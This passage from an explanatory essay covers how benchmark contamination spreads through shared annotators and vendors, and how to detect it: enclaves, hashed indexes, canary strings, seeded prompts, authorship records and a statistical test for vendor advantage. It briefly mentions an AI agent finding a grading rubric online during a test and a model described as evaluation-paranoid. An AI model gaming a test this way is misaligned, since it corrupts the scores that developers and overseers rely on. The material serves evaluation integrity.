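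Of these, LIMA's split comes closest to fixing annotator overlap, because different people wrote the training and test questions. But the two groups were colleagues on one project and may have had similar ideas of a good question. OpenAI's split dealt with customers who ask the same thing repeatedly, but did not separate the contractors who wrote training answers from those who judged the results. Meta's rule prevented engineers from tuning the model to the test, but it wouldn't stop an annotator from writing for both the training and test sets.

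Bansal and Maini recommend internal walls to separate staff within the vendor. They also propose that each evaluator publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", which would have disclosed OpenAI's involvement to FrontierMath's contributors and readers from the beginning. The statement would not have kept any problems out of training, and it would be most useful to readers if it also listed who had access to the questions and answers, as Epoch AI's disclosures now do.

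Separating a vendor's testing and training divisions would stop a project manager in one from opening the other's files. It works less well for freelancers, who don't belong to a division. The same freelancer could work for the testing side in March and the training side in May without any staff member breaching the separation. To prevent this, the vendor would have to record which side each contractor has worked for and withhold some assignments on that basis.

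Some bodies that run professional licensing exams bar people who write exam questions from teaching courses that prepare candidates for the exam. A question writer who taught such a course might honestly try to avoid the real questions and still spend more time on the topics she knew would come up. With the rule in place, the exam body doesn't have to judge her honesty or her memory.

The exam rule is easier to enforce because preparation courses advertise their teachers, whereas AI vendors hide clients behind project nicknames and forbid workers to name them. A vendor could still ask applicants what type of work they have done without asking who the client was. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* allows contractors to describe their projects publicly in general terms, for instance by saying that they invented coding problems that models couldn't solve. Such descriptions would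 identify some possible conflicts, though an applicant who wanted the job could leave out any projects that might disqualify them.

### The cost of keeping people apart

Keeping test writers and training writers separate is harder when fewer people are qualified. Suppose a vendor has 200 lawyers and needs 40 to write a test and 60 to write training prompts. If it chooses both groups at random, an average of 12 people (40 × 60 / 200) will be in both, and the chance of no overlap is less than one in a million. The vendor can easily avoid overlap by choosing the 60 training writers from the 160 lawyers who aren't writing the test. With only 80 lawyers, it would have to recruit and vet at least 20 more. It might find nobody to recruit for problems like those in FrontierMath's Tier 4, which very few people in the world can write.

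A vendor could reduce the number of people it has to keep apart by using fewer test authors. Ten lawyers could write Ana's 500-prompt privacy test if each wrote 50 prompts. But the test would then depend heavily on what those ten people find interesting, and a model could do well on it while failing in situations none of them thought of.

Separation also conflicts with how vendors hire people. HumanSignal tells its workers that it won't control when or where they work, and that they can work for anyone else, including through other crowdsourcing services. This independence supports the company's position that they are contractors, not employees. A vendor that controlled whom its workers worked for might find that position harder to defend, and might have to offer them steady work or benefits in return.

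Moonvalley also calls its annotators independent contractors, but bars them from similar work for any competitor for a year after the agreement ends. It doesn't promise them any projects and can end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice. An annotator could therefore finish one short project and then be barred from similar work for competitors for a year. Some US states, notably California, refuse to enforce most bans of this kind. The ban also does little to protect a test's integrity, since Moonvalley can assign the same annotator to both testing and training.

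A narrower rule would cost workers much less. A developer could keep Ana from working on privacy training data for the model that takes her test while the test is in use, but let her write about contract law or work for other developers. If it considered even that restriction unfair, it could pay her for the assignments she had to refuse. To apply the rule across several vendors, the developer would need them all to use the same identifier for each author, because Ana's name, like the client's, may never leave the vendor that hired her.

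## Checks on data that vendors deliver

A developer with its own private test can compare every delivery against it before training. Word matching will still miss paraphrased questions, and comparing embeddings raises false alarms. Anthropic concedes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that decontamination is "not an exact science", and suspects that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition.

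Checking delivered data for test questions is harder for an outside evaluator, because the evaluator holds the test, the developer holds the training data, and neither wants to share. Sending the questions to the developer would create the exposure the evaluator wants to rule out. The vendor may have both files, but its confidentiality terms may forbid comparing them.

### Comparing files without sharing them

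The simplest solution is for the developer to run the check and report only the counts. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) provides a matching script for this. Writer, an AI company, ran it on its pre-training and instruction-tuning data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 tests. The developer must be able to read the tests to run the script, so it can't keep a holdout set secret. Few developers adopted the procedure, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives.

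Alternatively, both sides could give their files to a third party they trust, such as an auditor. A secure enclave can replace some of that trust. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides can check before they send anything.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of an enclave to test one organisation's proprietary model on another's closed benchmark. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the model from the evaluators. The protection was incomplete because the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services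 verified the signed record.

That arrangement stops a test from leaking while a model takes it, but it can't show whether a contractor had already carried a prompt into Gemini's training data. An enclave could also hold a test and a vendor's delivery, search them for matches in meaning, and release only the number of matches, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Computing would be a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues found were the main bottleneck. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured the time and data transfer needed to run models on private tests. With Llama 2 7B, an enclave took about 1% longer per item than an ordinary server. A purely cryptographic method, which requires no trusted machine, took 12.3 seconds per item instead of 0.05 and sent almost 200 terabytes of data for 5,153 items.

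A developer could still defeat any of these checks by submitting a clean file and training on another. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a tamper-resistant record of the training run that lets an outsider check whether a passage was in the data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and later answers auditors' questions about the data without revealing it. An auditor could ask, for example, how many training items match a test.

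### Comparing encoded items

Two parties can also compare codes instead of text. A hash function turns a passage into a short code that is hard to reverse. Identical passages get identical codes, but changing one letter produces a completely different code.

In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme split training data into 50-character blocks and store the blocks' hashes in a compact index called a Bloom filter. A test owner with a copy of the index can look up every 50-character run in its questions without sending them to anyone. A search of the index always finds a stored block but sometimes reports one that isn't there. The developers of the code-writing model *StarCoder* (2023) published such an index of their training data, which is about 3% of the data's size. That index covers public code, not contractors' work, but a developer could index a vendor's delivery in the same way.

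The method can miss copied passages shorter than 99 characters, because they may not contain a whole block. At Marone and Van Durme's rate of one false match in 1,000 lookups, a clean 200-character prompt, which contains 151 runs to look up, has about a 14% chance of producing at least one. A clean test of 500 such prompts would produce about 70 false alarms. Requiring two matches exactly 50 characters apart would remove nearly all of them, but the method could then miss copied passages shorter than 149 characters.

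Private set intersection reveals less. According to *Federated Analytics* (2023), it lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common and learn nothing else. Businesses use it to work out how much of their revenue comes from an online advertisement. An evaluator using hashes or private set intersection could find Ana's landlord prompt if she had pasted it into a delivery, but not if she had rewritten it to feature a lodger.

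### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that a test's owner puts in the test files. Developers can search their data for it and discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on such a document. The practice began with BIG-bench, a public benchmark from 2022.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduces the BIG-bench canary string and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string, so a model could learn it without seeing any test questions. A follow-up, *reasons to care about canary strings*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduces the string. A commenter there with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google filters out text containing the benchmark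 questions, whether or not the text also contains the string.

To find leaks through people, searching for the questions themselves works better than searching for a canary, a string of random characters added to the test file. A canary would reveal that a project manager had uploaded a whole test file to the wrong project. But if Ana retypes her landlord prompt from memory, she has no reason to include the canary, and she may never have seen it if the vendor's software showed her only the prompt. Putting the canary inside every prompt wouldn't help much, because anyone reusing a prompt would delete the obviously meaningless text.

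### Seeded items

A seeded item carries its marker in the story, where it is more likely to survive rewriting. The test's owner invents prompts with an unusual detail and places each in only one project or stage of the work. If the detail turns up in a training delivery, it shows where the leak probably began. For Ana's privacy test, the seeds might be:

| Where the owner places the seed | Unusual detail | Likely route if it reappears |
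|---|---|---|
| Sample items in the vendor's instructions | The tenant breeds salamanders in the bath | The vendor reused the instructions |
| Prompts that one group of annotators reviews | The tenant repairs accordions at night | An annotator reused a prompt |
| A consumer chatbot account that allows training | The tenant stores a stranger's wedding cake | A worker drafted with that chatbot |

Seeds also let the test's owner keep the real questions private. Because seeds don't count towards the score, the owner can give them to the developer once a delivery arrives. The developer can then search the delivery for them by any method.

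A match wouldn't necessarily show who was responsible. Forty people may have read the same instructions, and one of them may have pasted the sample into a chatbot that someone else used. Giving each annotator a different seed would narrow the search.

Finding no seeds is weaker evidence than finding one. If each seed has a 2% chance of reappearing, 50 seeds give a 64% chance of at least one match, and 150 give 95%. If the chance is only 0.2%, there would be no match about three times out of four, even with 150 seeds. The seeds also have to be good prompts, since nobody will reuse a bad one.

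### Records of who wrote each item

Someone who finds a suspicious match needs to know who wrote both items and when. A useful record would give each author a permanent code and list the project, the date, the reviewers who saw the item, and any source or chatbot the author used. Even when no items match, the developer could use these records to measure annotator overlap by counting how many test authors had written training data, and could report the model's score on their items separately.

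Few public descriptions of private tests are this detailed. Trask and colleagues mention that the suppliers of AILuminate's prompts worked under strict nondisclosure and "origination" requirements, but do not say how anyone checks compliance.

Private set intersection works better for matching authors than for matching questions, because people keep the same tax number even when they reword a question. By comparing tax numbers, two vendors could find the people who work for both, even under different names. Workers might reasonably object to a vendor learning that they also work for a rival. A version that reveals only the number of shared workers would protect them, but the vendors wouldn't know whom to reassign.

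Records can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported that the model was trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected the card to say that it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The scores in the corrected card came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. A vendor that tracks thousands of freelancers has many more opportunities for such mistakes.

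### Which safeguard each route defeats

The August 2026 taxonomy by Angulo and colleagues, which sorts contamination by the safeguard it defeats, has five types:

| Type | What reaches the model | Main safeguards | Example for the privacy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Withholding the test, removing matches | Ana resells the landlord prompt |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | Tracking sources | Ana adapts a court case that is also in the training data |
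| Temporal | An outcome the item asks the model to predict | Using events still unresolved when training ends | A court decides a case before training ends |
| Distributional | The pattern of the items | Altering or regenerating items | Forty writers imitate the landlord prompt |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolating the model, reviewing its logs | An AI agent finds the rubric online |

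Each of the three human routes can cause more than one type of contamination. A shared vendor causes a direct leak if it delivers the landlord prompt itself, and distributional contamination if its writers produce new prompts in the same style. A chatbot causes a direct leak if it repeats a test question to Bruno, and distributional contamination if it only gives him and Ana the same stock scenarios.

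Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether withholding the test would have prevented the exposure. When an annotator reuses a test item as training data, the contamination is usually direct, even if she rewords the item. But if she sells a prompt as training material and later offers it for a test, the case fits the derivative type better, because the test item came from the old prompt and withholding the test would be too late to prevent the exposure. An evaluator therefore has to check where new test items came from, as well as where they might go.

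Few developers or evaluators report checks on the data that vendors deliver. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and only 21% mentioned any control against direct contamination for the score under review. They propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer if a reason is given. An evaluator could use the form to record that a developer had refused to search its vendors' deliveries.

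### A test for vendor advantage

Annotator overlap may leave no matching text at all, but it can show up in scores. Suppose a developer trains a model on vendor A's data, then asks vendors A and B to write new test items to the same brief. It gives both sets to this model and to a comparison model that has never trained on A's data. The results, in invented figures, are:

| | A's new items | B's new items | Difference |
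|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A's data | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
| Comparison model | 78% | 77% | 1 point |

The comparison model's results suggest that A's items are about one point easier. The other model's advantage on A's items is six points, so the excess is 6 − 1 = 5 points.

To judge whether chance could explain this, treat the four scores as independent. With *n* items from each vendor, the standard error of the excess is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four scores, where *p* is the share of correct answers. For 400 items:

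√((0.1204 + 0.1600 + 0.1716 + 0.1771) / 400) ≈ 0.040, or 4 points

The 95% margin is then about 8 points either way, so an excess of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 items per vendor, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the 95% range for the same excess is roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points. A test of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point advantage.

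The true standard error may be smaller than 4 points, because both models answer the same items. If exactly one of the two models is right on 14% of the items in each set, the standard error with 400 items per set is about 2.6 points. But if ten people each wrote 40 of A's 400 items, one author's habits could affect all 40, and the true error could be larger.

A real excess could also have causes other than the authors' habits:

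- A's data may cover tenancy law especially well, and A's new items may ask about it more often.
- A's reviewers may apply the same grading rules to the test as they did to the training data.
- A's "new" items may include old training prompts.
- The two models may differ in ways that have nothing to do with A's data, unless the developer trained both from the same starting point on equal amounts of data.

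The developer could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. It could have B's graders mark A's items, or balance the topics in the two sets. It could also ask A for another set from people who wrote none of the training data. If the excess disappears with the new authors, the original authors' habits or reused prompts are the likely cause. If it remains, the developer should look at A's instructions, which both groups followed.
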